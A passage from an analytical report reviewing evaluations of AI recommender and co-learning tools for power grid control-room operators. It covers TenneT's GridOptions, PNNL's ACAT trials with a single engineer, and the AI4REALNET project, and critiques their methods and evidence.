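Planning a day's congestion management surely takes some mental effort, so the operators were probably rating only the session itself, in which they opened a dashboard, read some tables and picked a plan with no deadline. They may also have been generous because the tool's developers were their colleagues. Either way, the score applies to using GridOptions in a quiet session. The workload of the job, including the checks an operator would make before switching anything, could be much higher.

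The study also has no workload score for the same tasks without GridOptions, so it cannot show that the tool reduces workload. Viebahn and colleagues present their results as a baseline for comparing future releases and other tools, but this won't work for workload because no later version can score below zero. A harder set of tasks would make a better baseline.

The operators rated the tool's usability favourably on every statement except the one about being well integrated, which they marked 3 or 4 out of 5. If the three scores were 90, 92.5 and 92.5, each operator's answers fell only three or four points short of the maximum of 40, and integration accounts for one or two of those points. The lower integration rating fits what Koster observed in the same control room, where operators constantly compare many separate systems, to which GridOptions adds one more.

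### Trust in what?

Viebahn and colleagues adapted the trust questionnaire from an existing one on trust in automation. It covered general confidence in AI decision tools, familiarity with them, and willingness to use them in daily work after a first try. All eight operators answered, and the overall score was 69.2. They had little familiarity with AI tools, were neutral about relying on AI, and differed in how much transparency they needed. They were positive about AI's potential to support their work, even though the researchers describe them as a rather conservative group.

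The score reflects attitudes to AI more than views of GridOptions. An operator could distrust AI in general and still rely on this tool after learning every plan on its list, or trust AI in general and not rely on the tool. "AI" is also an odd label for GridOptions, which calculates the flows for each arrangement the way an engineer would, but far more often. Some of the answers might have been different if the researchers had described it as a planning calculator.

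The eight users wanted different amounts of transparency, so a single explanation style will probably suit some and annoy others. The published answers do not show which operators wanted more transparency, or whether they were the ones who needed help in the walkthrough.

### Twenty steps and a perfect match

The most original part of the study is a pair of new measures built on the Joint Control Framework, which Lundberg and Johansson developed to describe how people and automation share a task over time. An analyst breaks the activity into steps on a timeline, marks each one as a perception, a decision or an action, and assigns it a level of abstraction. The levels run from the physical (the loading of one line) up through plans, values and goals to the operator's overall framing of the situation ("tomorrow will be congested").

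The researchers compared the recordings with the pattern of steps they expected the design to produce. Design accuracy is the similarity between the expected and observed patterns, and consistency across users is 100 minus the standard deviation between operators. The article gives no method for turning a difference between two sequences of steps into a number.

The observed pattern has 20 steps in three phases:

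- Start (steps 1 to 4). The operator decides to analyse the next day's congestion, opens GridOptions, decides which day and version of the data to use, and selects it.
- Problem identification (steps 5 to 10). The operator reads the overview of the default plan, spots the congested hours and decides to look closer. They then open the detailed table, see which lines and transformers are overloaded, and compare how badly.
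- Problem solving (steps 11 to 20). The operator decides that remedial actions are necessary, adds the proposed plans to the overview, identifies the best one and examines it in the same way as the default plan. They then open the substation drawing and read which switches to move.

Design accuracy was 100, meaning the researchers saw no unexpected steps. Consistency was 99.3, and the only deviation was that operators sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew the switching actions. This suggests the tool was still using a list of familiar plans.

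A near-perfect match was likely from the start, so these scores mean less than they would if operators had many ways to go wrong. Six of the 20 steps are actions. One selects the data, and the other five only open the tool or a view within it. There is no button to change a plan, add a constraint or test an idea, so operators can do little that the designers didn't expect. The order is also largely fixed, because nobody can read the overview before opening the tool. All three operators had also practised the correct path in the walkthrough.

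The measures also do not capture the most important step, step 14, "identify best strategy". An operator who picks the best plan and one who picks the worst would produce the same pattern if both then open the detailed table. Recordings also do not show perceptions and decisions directly, so the analyst has to infer them from what the operator clicks or says.

The measures could still be useful for a different tool. Koster used the same framework to map the unexpected overload described above. The operator moved between the grid map, the forecast, the contingency studies and the redispatch system, tried two ideas that failed, and looked for the cause while waiting for the fix to take effect, rather than working through 20 steps in order. If a future assistant let operators propose and refine plans, comparing expected with actual behaviour could reveal flaws in its design.

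The most useful finding for GridOptions may be that operators skipped drawings. Skipping them saves time and is harmless when the operator actually knows the plan, but it becomes risky after an update replaces a familiar plan with a similar one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues suggest that the tool could alert operators when it recommends a plan they have not seen before, which would address this risk.

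### Calm sessions, good advice and familiar faces

Viebahn and colleagues list several limits. Results might differ under stress or a high workload. The tool never gave a poor recommendation, so the study could not show whether operators would notice one. Operators made few mistakes, so the study showed little about how they recover from them. The researchers expect that, with a workload this low, people with less trust in AI would check the tool's output more. They call it "an open question" whether using GridOptions builds trust in someone who starts with little. They also expect that showing operators the pros and cons of several plans will limit over-reliance and under-reliance, but these sessions did not test that.

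The evaluators pay less attention to their own position. Viebahn led both the 2024 paper on the tool and its evaluation. Of the evaluation's five authors, Viebahn and Ayedh worked at TenneT, and Ayedh was also at Fontys University, as was Keijzers. Lundberg and Bång were at Linköping University in Sweden, and Lundberg is one of the developers of the framework behind the new measures. Outside researchers therefore took part, but the people who ran the evaluation had a stake in the tool or the method.

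TenneT involved operators throughout development so that the dashboard would fit how they think and work. Because the tool had only eight users, some of those who rated it had probably helped to shape it. Their involvement may well be why the tool is easy to use, but it also makes the scores a poor guide to how operators at another TSO, who had no say in the design, would react to it.

An outside group could check these results with fairly little effort. The article omits the tasks and questionnaires for lack of space, but the researchers offer to share them on request, and the evaluation took one session with each operator and a second with three of them. Another TSO would need its own grid model and list of plans. It could also fill gaps in TenneT's evaluation, starting by having operators do the same tasks without the tool.

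## What happened when operators solved grid problems with and without a recommender?

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, made the comparison that TenneT's evaluation lacked, using a different tool called the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool (ACAT). In results from 2022, a power engineer solved simulated grid problems with and without ACAT. He cleared every violation in most scenarios either way, took longer with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, and often ignored it. Because ACAT was an early prototype and he was the only participant, the study is more useful as a lesson in how to run such a test than as evidence on whether recommenders help. The comparison is still worth making, because an operator who completes a walkthrough with a tool might have found the same plan sooner without it.

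### Two papers about one engineer

PNNL published the results in two papers that look like two studies. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to measure performance, mental strain and trust together, and tries it on a single "pilot participant". *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports on the tool's usability, also with a single participant.

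Both papers describe the same tool, room and three part-day sessions, so they almost certainly cover the same experiment, and the usability paper doesn't independently confirm the methods paper. The methods paper has seven scenarios. The usability paper mentions six, but its trust results cover seven, five that fit a pattern and two that don't.

The participant was a research engineer with a PhD in power systems. He had worked for several utilities and had experience in real-time control rooms, but he was not a working operator at the time. The team settled for one person because the study was time-consuming and the pandemic made operators hard to recruit.

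### How a trial worked

PNNL has a replica of a utility control room, with 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. Several people would normally share the work, but the engineer did all of it. One console stood in for the live grid, and he could try out ideas on a second one first. He also had a printed operations manual. The simulated grid was a standard test model with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. He had never seen this grid, the manual or ACAT before, and had a training session on the first day.

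In each trial, contingency analysis showed that losing some line or transformer would break a limit, and the engineer had to find a fix and carry it out on the live console. The methods paper describes an example in which losing one line would drop the voltage at a substation to 80% of its normal level. The manual gives operators 15 minutes to respond. The operator first looks for nearby equipment that could support the voltage and finds none. No generator is running nearby, but one could start, so the operator requests it. The voltage is still too low and there are no more generators, so the operator cuts off power to some customers (load shedding). The operator then checks that the fix has not caused new violations.

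ACAT proposed a solution to the whole problem as text on a large monitor, and the engineer could ignore its advice. ACAT's algorithm compared the current situation with grid states known to be stable and worked out steps to reach one. A neural network trained on many simulated cases then checked those steps for new violations. PNNL rated ACAT at 3 on the nine-point scale of technology readiness, meaning that the core idea had worked in analysis and experiments but not yet in a realistic setting.

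The team recorded:

- completion time, from the appearance of the problem to the fix
- a system penalty, which adds up how far equipment is still outside its limits (zero means the fix worked)
- an action penalty, which adds up how much the engineer changed, because moving generation costs money and switching equipment can break it
- heart rate variability, from a chest harness (the gaps between heartbeats vary less under mental strain)
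- two questionnaires after each trial, NASA-TLX for workload and one on trust in either ACAT or the manual

### Slower in four scenarios, faster in three

The engineer solved each scenario with and without ACAT, and the design called for the two attempts to be on different days. The table shows his first attempt without ACAT and his attempt with it. The action penalties are for what he did on the live console.

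| Scenario | Difficulty | Tried first | Seconds without / with ACAT | Action penalty without / with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage collapse on long lines | Medium | With | 605 / 721 | 448 / 592 |
| Possible blackout | Hard | With | 560 / 746 | 565 / 876 |
| Line overloads in the west | Easy | With | 417 / 630 | 568 / 491 |
| Voltage collapse in the west | Medium | With | 289 / 148 | 203 / 370 |
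| Overload in the south | Medium | Without | 468 / 918 | 369 / 182 |
| High voltage in the north | Easy | Without | 591 / 0 | 2.3 / 1.2 |
| High voltage in the west | Easy | Not stated | 462 / 103 | 77 / 296 |

Across all seven scenarios, he averaged 467 seconds with ACAT and 485 without. But the ACAT average includes a time of 0 for a scenario that he solved from memory as soon as he saw it. Without that scenario, the averages are 544 seconds with ACAT and 467 without, so which condition looks faster depends on a single trial. Wenskovitch and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of ACAT on completion time (p = 0.69), which is unsurprising with so few trials.

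The quality of the fixes was also mixed. In four scenarios he cleared every violation with and without ACAT, so the tool could not improve that result. His action penalty was higher with ACAT in four scenarios and lower in three. The penalty improved most for the overload in the south, where it halved, but he took nearly twice as long, just over 15 minutes. He distrusted the recommendation and ran extra checks on it.

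The possible blackout should have been ACAT's best chance to help, because the normal contingency analysis failed to produce a solution and left the operator with only the manual and the recommender. He solved the problem both with and without ACAT. The methods paper calls his action penalty with ACAT "slightly higher", which fits the 17% difference on the trial console, but the penalty was 55% higher on the live console.

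These figures compare trials with and without access to ACAT. According to the methods paper, the engineer avoided using it in many of the scenarios where it was available, because reading its advice took longer than solving the problem himself. Some of the "with ACAT" trials may therefore differ from the others only in having an extra screen that he ignored.

### Practice mattered more than the tool

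The engineer repeated three scenarios without ACAT. His time fell from 591 to 194 seconds on the northern high-voltage problem, from 468 to 150 seconds on the southern overload, and from 462 to 190 seconds on the western high-voltage problem. The repeats took about a third to two fifths of the original time.

The order of the trials therefore matters. The methods paper describes trials that alternated between the two conditions, but it also reports that the first two both had ACAT, and the third scenario appears to have started with ACAT as well. He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios, including these three. He was new to the grid, so he might have been just as slow without it.

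Practice can't explain why he was slower with ACAT on the southern overload, which he had already solved, or faster with ACAT on the western voltage collapse, which he was attempting for the first time. But his fix for the voltage collapse with ACAT left more violations than his later one without it, with a system penalty of 79 against 46. He had found a plan on the trial console that cleared every violation, then skipped a step on the live console because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough.

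Practice can also make the recommender look good. In the northern high-voltage scenario, the operator cut the system penalty from 113 on his first attempt to 8 on his second, both without ACAT, and then repeated that solution with ACAT. In the western scenario, his rerun without ACAT and his attempt with it had identical action penalties, so he probably reused a solution there too.

Wenskovitch and colleagues acknowledge the risk of learning effects, but argue that penalties did not correlate with trial order and that differing penalties in many scenarios suggest the operator found new solutions rather than remembering old ones. This is reasonable for the quality of the fixes but not for speed, since someone who knows where the generators are will be faster even when trying something new. The operator may also have remembered ACAT's advice, because in four scenarios he saw its recommendation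 before solving the same problem without it. He told the researchers that he was faster later because he knew the grid better, not because he had seen the advice.

Giving operators each scenario twice, with and without the tool, holds its difficulty constant. If the scenarios differ between conditions, one set may be harder than the other. A trial could also put different people in each condition, so that nobody can remember a solution from the other one. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a control-room experiment of this kind for a process plant. Participants with AI support had fewer alarms and opened fewer screens, but when alarms flooded in, they found it hard to recover the plant while also following the recommendations. Trials with separate groups need more people because one group may happen to contain better operators.

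A grid trial could avoid most of these problems by using pairs of scenarios that experts judge equally hard. Operators would first practice until their times level off. Half would then use the tool on the first scenario of each pair, and the other half on the second.

### Strain, workload and trust

The operator's heart rate variability suggested more mental strain with ACAT in four of the six scenarios with enough data, though in one of them only some of the measures agreed. Of the other two scenarios, one suggested less strain with ACAT and one was mixed. Two of the clearest cases of more strain were the first two trials, when he would have been under more strain anyway. The methods paper also lists the possible blackout as more taxing with ACAT in one place and as similar with and without it in another.

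In the usability paper, Wenskovitch and colleagues averaged the operator's heart data over all trials. His strain rose between the third and fifth minute both with and without ACAT, though slightly earlier with it, and was similar in the two conditions once he had reached a solution. They suggest that he distrusted the tool and thought harder about its advice. They also suggest that finishing quickly spares operators heavy strain, since trials under five minutes showed less of it. But easy problems are both quicker to solve and less tiring, so this doesn't show that a faster tool would help.

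On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, the operator reported almost the same workload with and without ACAT. His average ratings for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration were between 1.3 and 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 5. He gave himself the top mark for performance in every scenario, including the western voltage collapse, where he left violations on the live console both times. A walkthrough with a questionnaire, which relies on the operator's own ratings, would have missed those errors.

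In the trust questionnaire, he rated each tool's reliability, competence and understandability, as well as his faith in it and personal attachment to it, on a scale from 1 to 5. In five of the seven scenarios, his average trust was between 1.7 and 2.3 for ACAT and between 3.0 and 3.3 for the manual. The manual's scores were only middling, perhaps because it was also new to him.

After the first trial, he rated ACAT's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as the manual's. These ratings fell within a few trials and stayed low, while his ratings of faith and attachment rose slightly from a very low start. He gave 1.9 to the statement that he understood how ACAT would help with his decisions, while the other three statements about understanding it averaged between 2.4 and 2.6. He may have had a fair idea of what the tool did without seeing why he needed it.

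### What he objected to

In the interviews, the engineer explained why he preferred the manual and his own judgement:

- ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number, while operators know substations by name. He had to translate each recommendation before he could use it, and said operators would not have time for this in an emergency.
- It recommended load shedding too often. He solved every scenario without it.
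- It rarely proposed raising generation, and never proposed switching lines or starting plants that were offline, both of which are common fixes.
- It left out information that an operator would need, such as reactive power, the part of the power flow that supports voltage.
- He had not used it long enough to know how reliable it was.

Developers could fix the bus numbers quickly, and a guided walkthrough would probably have caught the problem. The load shedding is a deeper problem, because a plan can satisfy every limit in the simulator and still be one no operator would carry out. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that making the tool more transparent may not be enough to build trust, and that developers should also improve its advice. The operator's distrust looks fairly sensible on this evidence, but the two papers don't score ACAT's recommendations separately, so they don't show how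 often he was wrong to ignore them.

### The person improved the tool more than the reverse

The team said it planned a larger study with several engineers. *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023) may be part of that study. It describes experiments with "operations engineering staff" on the same 118-bus grid, using a recommender that matches the description of ACAT. The paper compares a person using the tool, a person working alone and the tool alone on the part of the action penalty that covers continuous changes, such as raising or lowering a generator's output.

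The person with the recommender, ACAT, did as well as or better than the person alone in 57% of scenarios. This is weak support for ACAT, because ties count in its favour and a person with a useless tool would also do better about half the time. The person with ACAT did better than ACAT alone in 83% of scenarios, so the person's contribution improved results more reliably than ACAT's did.

It is unclear how much of this evidence is new. Four out of seven is 57%, and the methods paper has seven scenarios, so some of the trials may be the same. The word "staff" suggests that more than one person took part, but the abstract doesn't give a number. This is the most recent study of the recommender on the publication list of *Black Lightning*, the PNNL project behind this work.

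### North American work since 2023

PNNL has since worked with actual operators, but on training them. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, reports that operators from four utilities took part in simulator sessions in the same control room, without an AI recommender. A trainer paused the sessions periodically to ask what had changed, what state the grid was in and what would happen next, and rated the answers from 1 to 5. These questions captured only part of the operators' thinking, which moved quickly from understanding the situation to planning a response.

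Fallon's team now plans to log which displays operators open after an event and compare this with an ideal workflow. They have two formulas:

- Content accuracy = TP / (TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of steps that appear in both workflows, FP the number of extra steps, and FN the number of missing ones.
- Order accuracy = L / K, where K is the number of shared steps and L is the length of the longest sequence of them that appears in the same order in both.

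Suppose the ideal order is alarms, grid map, generation, voltage, and an operator opens alarms, generation, grid map, weather. Three steps match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so order accuracy is 67%. Another laboratory could calculate these scores from the same logs, which it could not do with TenneT's "design accuracy". The scores would suit a recommender trial well because they could show whether operators still look at the grid map when they have a recommended answer on screen.

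PNNL is also developing AI literacy training, in which staff sort examples that a model got right and wrong to learn where it fails. Such training might have helped ACAT's participant, who said he couldn't judge how reliable the tool was.

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory called its report on eGridGPT, an assistant built on a language model, the first research effort to apply such models to decisions in the grid control room. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) describes how eGridGPT combines a language model with grid simulations to deal with floods of up to 1,000 alarms per hour. In Kroposki's example, an operator asks it to check the alarms and run simulations. It reports overloaded lines and falling frequency, and proposes steps such as redispatch, which the operator approves or rejects. Like ACAT, eGridGPT works in assistance mode, but the operator converses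 with it instead of reading text on a monitor. Kroposki gives no measurements of operators, and his slides list how to validate the AI's performance as an open question.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) has presented applications for alarm management, planning studies and weather data. According to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of an industry panel by the software vendor OATI, the California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid, already uses several AI agents in production to manage equipment outages. If the California ISO published which of the agents' outputs its staff accepted, changed and rejected, that would be better evidence than any simulator trial so far.

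Searches up to October 2026 found no published study that measured how North American operators perform with a language-model assistant. The ACAT trials are not a substitute, because a language model could easily use substation names and explain its reasons, which would address some of the engineer's complaints. It might also make a poor load-shedding recommendation more convincing than ACAT's terse text did, and nobody has tested whether operators would still reject it.

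## What are the European co-learning projects testing, and what have they reported?

The assistants at TenneT and PNNL give operators recommendations but do not learn from their responses. The AI4REALNET project, which includes TenneT and RTE, aims for co-learning, in which the operator and the AI learn from each other. As of October 2026, its researchers have published a framework, a method for designing tools that teach, a test protocol and open-source software, but no measurements of co-learning with grid operators. Apart from the GridOptions evaluation, their published work with grid operators consists of two observation sessions at TenneT. Those sessions led to a detailed design for joint planning, which operators have not yet tried.

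### Three networks, one framework

AI4REALNET runs from October 2023 to March 2027 with a budget of just under €4 million, according to *AINETUS*, a February 2026 presentation by Ricardo Bessa. Bessa coordinates the project at INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute. Besides the two TSOs, the partners include IRT SystemX, which ran RTE's cockpit project, enliteAI, and universities in Milan, Amsterdam and Delft. *Improving the trustworthiness of critical systems with AI*, a page from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), also lists the railway companies SBB and Deutsche Bahn and air traffic control services in several countries as partners.

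The researchers are working on three levels of automation: people in control with help from AI, co-learning, and full AI control. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, lists a simulator for each sector: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. The project plans to validate its methods on six use cases across the three sectors.

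Grid operators, train dispatchers and air traffic controllers all run networks with limited capacity and have to reroute power or traffic when something fails. Leyli-abadi and colleagues compared how the three groups make decisions and found that railways and air traffic resemble each other most. A good result with train dispatchers would therefore be stronger evidence about air traffic controllers than about grid operators.

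The framework connects the operator and the AI to the same simulated or real network. They receive information about it and exchange proposals and feedback through an interface. Software monitors the AI's behaviour, and a regulatory officer checks whether the final decision complies with standards. In a control room, an operator may have 15 minutes to solve the whole problem, so the compliance check would probably have to be automatic or happen afterwards.

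### What the AI could learn from an operator

Under this framework, the AI looks for upcoming problems and proposes a remedial action. The operator accepts, rejects or changes it, and the AI uses the response to improve later proposals. The response may show the operator's preferences, meaning how they trade off one goal against another, or correct an error, such as treating a substation as available when a crew is working there.

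Plans A and B from the GridOptions example show how an AI could learn a preference. A peaks at 98% with two switching moves, and B at 88% with six. Let w be the number of percentage points of loading that one switching move is worth to the operator, with the lower total being better:

- The operator picks plan A over plan B. This means that 98 + 2w is less than 88 + 6w, so w is more than 2.5.
- The next day, the operator picks a plan that peaks at 90% with five moves over one that peaks at 97% with three. This means that 90 + 5w is less than 97 + 3w, so w is less than 3.5.

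After the operator has made two choices, the AI can estimate that a switching move is worth about three points to them, and rank tomorrow's plans accordingly. Inverse reinforcement learning, one of the methods the project is developing, similarly infers a person's goals from their behaviour, but on a larger scale.

The estimate is accurate only if the AI understands why the operator chose a plan. If the operator rejected plan B because of the crew in the substation, the AI would wrongly conclude that the operator dislikes switching. Asking the operator for a reason would help, but it adds work at a busy moment. The AI could also end up learning from its own rankings, because if operators tend to accept whichever plan is listed first, their choices will seem to confirm the order it gave them.

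Operators will also disagree with each other. An AI that averages the preferences of eight people may suit none of them, while one that adapts to each person could recommend a different plan after every shift change. A TSO may not want individual operators' preferences to determine how much risk it takes with the grid.

CORDIS's summary of the work up to September 2025 describes several methods of this kind, including one in which the AI's degree of autonomy can change. The summary reports no results from real operators teaching an AI.

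### What an operator could learn from the AI

Leyli-abadi and colleagues want operators to learn more about the grid, what the AI can and cannot do, their own strengths and weaknesses, and how their decisions affect those of their colleagues. In *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) work out how an AI might teach some of this. They argue that an AI that only gives answers teaches operators little and may erode their skills, much as students don't learn to solve maths problems from a teacher who just tells them the answer.

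They take their learning targets from Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who divided situation awareness into three levels. The two parallel lines from the start of the report illustrate them:

- Perception: the operator notices that both lines are at 60%.
- Comprehension: the operator understands that losing one would overload the other.
- Projection: the operator expects the wind to pick up in the afternoon and make the problem worse.

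Hamouche and colleagues add decision-making, meaning knowing how to respond. For the learning process, they use the education theorist David Kolb's cycle, in which a person has an experience, reflects on it, draws a general lesson and tries the lesson out.

Suppose an operator expects an overload to clear by 15:00, but it lasts until 17:00. The AI could help improve the operator's projection. Before the event, it would show several ways the situation could develop. Afterwards, it would compare the operator's expectation with what happened and ask which signals had led to that expectation. It would then rank the signals that best predict a bottleneck and let the operator try other responses in a simulation. The table lists some of the corresponding functions for the other three targets.

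| Phase of the cycle | Perception | Comprehension | Decision-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Mark emerging bottlenecks | Show how disruptions are connected | Show how each option would change key indicators |
| Reflection | Replay an event and show where the operator was looking | Compare the operator's priorities with the AI's | Replay the decision and its trade-offs |
| General lesson | Prompt the operator to write if-then rules | Compare the operator's rules with the AI's | Draft a rule from similar cases that went well |
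| Trying it out | Practise new ways of scanning the network | Change the weight of different signals and see how the AI's reading changes | Test two decisions in a simulation |

Each function uses one or more of four types of support. Transparency gives information or explanations, exploration lets operators test ideas, animation prompts them to think, and mirroring shows them their own habits. Most recommenders offer only transparency. The design therefore requires much more work from operators than GridOptions or ACAT does. It is unclear when they would have time for it, though replaying an event is easier on a quiet night shift than during a storm.

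Mirroring could also be unpopular with operators. Showing them where they looked requires eye tracking or something like it, and some of the proposed functions would show them a colleague's attention patterns or their own decision biases. A TSO that stored this data would have a detailed record of each employee's mistakes, and operators may want to know who can see that record before they agree to use the system.

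Comparisons with the AI are also useful only when the AI is right. Hamouche and colleagues suggest highlighting areas that the AI classifies as stable but the operator does not. If the operator is right, they could learn from a persuasive display to ignore a real warning sign.

Their paper is conceptual, and they leave testing to later studies. A test would need to measure what operators can do without the AI, both before and after a period of using it. It would also need a comparison group that practised with ordinary tools. The PNNL engineer got much faster through practice alone, so improvement would not show that operators had learned anything from the AI.

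### Sixty-two indicators

AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* (deliverable D4.1) sets out two validation campaigns in realistic simulated environments. According to CORDIS, it contains 62 indicators and 12 scenarios for assessing the AI's reliability, adaptability and efficiency. Some programs disturb the simulation with cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the researchers measure how well the system recovers.

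CORDIS's summary names these human-centred measures, which apply across the three sectors:

- workload, trust and user experience, which researchers are to assess as people use the InteractiveAI platform
- usability and collaboration
- co-learning, autonomy and long-term effects

The summary does not describe how researchers will measure each of these. NASA-TLX and SUS would be obvious choices for workload and usability. Co-learning and long-term effects are harder to measure because doing so requires repeated sessions with the same people, ideally over months. Two campaigns could provide this if the same operators took part in both. But the software will probably change between campaigns, so researchers would have to separate the effects of operator learning from those of software changes.

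Testing many indicators in a small trial also risks false positives. If researchers tested 20 human-centred indicators at the usual 5% significance level, they would expect one to look significant even if the assistant had no effect. Choosing two or three main indicators in advance would make a favourable result more convincing.

### Three ways to plan with an optimiser

The most concrete proposal for grid operators comes from TenneT and TU Delft. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) draws on two sessions in TenneT's control room, where senior and regional operators explained their reasoning aloud as they worked. These are almost certainly the two half-shifts that Koster describes in his thesis, so the paper adds a design but no new observations. Koster asked most of his questions in quiet moments to avoid distracting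 operators from critical tasks.

Koster and colleagues conclude that operators' decisions depend strongly on how much time they have and how uncertain the forecast is. A day ahead, operators have plenty of time but the forecast may be wrong, while in real time they know the problem but have to act quickly. The conclusion is plausible, but a single day of observation can only illustrate it, and the researchers did not measure how decisions changed with either factor.

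From this they derive three patterns of collaboration:

| | Real time | Intraday | Day-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Low | Medium | High |
| Aim | One plan that fixes the problem quickly | Several plans that can be applied in stages | Groups of plans for different forecasts |
| Operator's part | Narrow the search and carry out the plan | Set priorities, develop and compare plans | Identify patterns in the expected congestion |
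| AI's part | Search quickly | Search within the operator's constraints | Search across several possible forecasts |

In the real-time pattern, the AI detects that an outage has pushed the grid outside its limits and alerts the operator. The operator looks at the plans already prepared, then asks for a check with the latest data, limited to one region and less than five minutes. The check is an N−2 calculation, which tests whether the grid would survive another loss after the outage. The operator then chooses a plan from the results.

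The day-ahead pattern starts from four forecasts, all with congestion but in different places and of different severity. The operator picks two that diverge, requests plans for each, and has the AI test each forecast's plans against the other forecast. If no plan works well enough for both, the operator asks for additional switching steps. The operator then watches how well the resulting plan holds up as the forecast changes, rather than carrying it out right away.

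### An intraday plan, step by step

The operator and the AI interact most in the intraday pattern. For example, the morning forecast might show that one outage would push a line to 118% of its limit at 15:00.

1. The AI shows the expected congestion. The operator decides to prepare a plan in stages, because the forecast could still change.
2. The operator reviews the available plans and sees that most of the effective ones rearrange the same substation. This change alone would reduce the loading to 108%.
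3. The operator fixes that arrangement and asks the AI to find a second substation to change. The best result brings the loading down to 101%.
4. The operator accepts this, fixes both substations and asks for a further step to deal with the remaining overload. The AI returns results for two scenarios. With a third change, the loading would be 96% in one and 99% in the other.
5. The operator adopts the set of plans, and asks the AI to keep recalculating with new forecasts and to send an alert if the plans are no longer enough.

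The sequence comes from Koster and colleagues, and the percentages are illustrative. The plan lets the operator stop after the first or second change if the wind turns out weaker than expected.

Working in stages also makes the search much smaller. Suppose there are nine substations with ten possible arrangements each. There are 84 ways to choose three substations and 1,000 combinations of arrangements for each choice, so changing three at once gives 84,000 possible plans. Changing one substation at a time means testing 90, then 80, then 70 arrangements, or 240 in total. The operator can also understand each change before adding the next.

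This method can miss plans in which two changes help only when made together. If rearranging either of two substations alone makes the overload worse, the operator would reject both changes at the first stage, whereas an optimiser searching for whole plans could find the combination. This is a reason to show the operator some complete plans alongside the staged one. The pattern partly does this by starting from existing plans.

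None of the three patterns is co-learning, because the optimiser does not learn. It follows the operator's constraints for the current plan, but none of the patterns has it reuse them on the next problem. Koster calls it a preprogrammed optimisation algorithm and suggests that future systems could use records of plans and outcomes to improve it.

The real-time pattern also needs a much faster search than the optimisers described earlier, which were allowed 15 minutes to an hour. Limiting the search to one region would help, but Koster and colleagues give no computing times to show that five minutes is enough.

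### Two reviewers and no operators

Koster and colleagues turned the patterns into a prototype screen based on GridOptions. A timeline shows forecast congestion for the next 48 hours. The operator's saved plans and a record of the operator's requested searches appear below it. In Koster's version, the operator can also go back through older forecasts to see how the expected congestion developed and whether a plan was becoming less effective.

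No operators tested this prototype. Koster showed mock-ups to two people in separate one-hour online sessions: a researcher and control-room expert at TenneT, and the lead engineer of the optimiser on which he based the design. Koster says he did not involve operators because staff shortages made it impractical and a mock-up test would have told him less at such an early stage, when the systems behind the screen did not exist yet.

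The staffing problem is real, and PNNL also had trouble recruiting operators. The argument about timing is weaker, because RTE's operators commented on mock-ups before there was a finished assistant. An hour with two operators might have shown whether they wanted to steer a search.

Both reviewers liked following plans over time, which the engineer compared to watching clouds move on a rain radar. The researcher found the panel for managing search reports confusing and thought it drew attention to something irrelevant to the decision. Koster writes that the feedback "validates" the design, but feedback from two people involved in developing TenneT's tools can't establish how operators would use the design during a shift.

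More fundamentally, the engineer also questioned how much operators should steer the optimiser, since it should ideally do a perfect job by itself once someone has set the constraints. If he is right, the repeated exchanges in the intraday pattern are mainly a workaround for slow or incomplete software, and better optimisers will make them unnecessary. Koster answers that the AI lacks human judgement and awareness of the context, so operator and AI together can find better plans than either could alone.

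Researchers could test whether building plans in stages improves operators' understanding by giving two groups the same optimiser. One group would choose from a list of finished plans, and the other would build plans in stages. The researchers could compare the plans and the time taken, then remove the tool and ask each operator to adapt the plan to a changed forecast. If building plans in stages improves understanding, the second group should adapt them better, even if its original plans were no better.

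### The software is ahead of the results

AI4REALNET has brought its grid tools together in AINETUS, an open-source package now hosted by LF Energy. It combines InteractiveAI, the interface that came out of RTE's cockpit project, with the Grid2Op simulator and a set of learned agents. The interface shows the grid, a history of events, notifications and suggestions that the operator can adopt. Other components predict when an agent is about to fail, which teams struggled to do in RTE's 2021 competition.

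Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, a trade-press report, describes displays that let operators assess the grid and the AI's recommendations "immediately". Its description of the release cites no measurements to support this claim. Open-source code makes an independent trial easier because another laboratory could run the same assistant on the same simulated grid.

In February 2026, Bessa said the team planned to integrate the components in April 2026 on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) at RTE. This would let the components run together at RTE without putting them in its control room. He also listed releases planned for March and September 2026 and March 2027. LF Energy (2026) scheduled a talk about the package's components for 15 September 2026.

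Web searches up to October 2026 found no published results from operators using the integrated software. In April 2026, CORDIS listed 12 public deliverables and 20 publications. Judging by their titles, none reports the outcome of a validation campaign, and only the GridOptions evaluation by Viebahn and colleagues describes a study with grid operators. Most of the others concern algorithms and simulated grids, and a few, such as *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025), discuss principles.

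The published measurements with grid operators therefore come from eight people using an optimiser that does not learn. The project has reported progress on its learned agents, including one trained by imitation that did better than agents trained by reinforcement learning. These software results don't show whether an operator would accept an agent's advice or learn from it.

It is too early to call the missing results a failure. The project runs until March 2027, and studies with people usually come after the software is stable. The researchers may also have run internal tests without publishing the results. But they have little time left to observe learning over several months, and a trial that starts near the end may be limited to a few short sessions.

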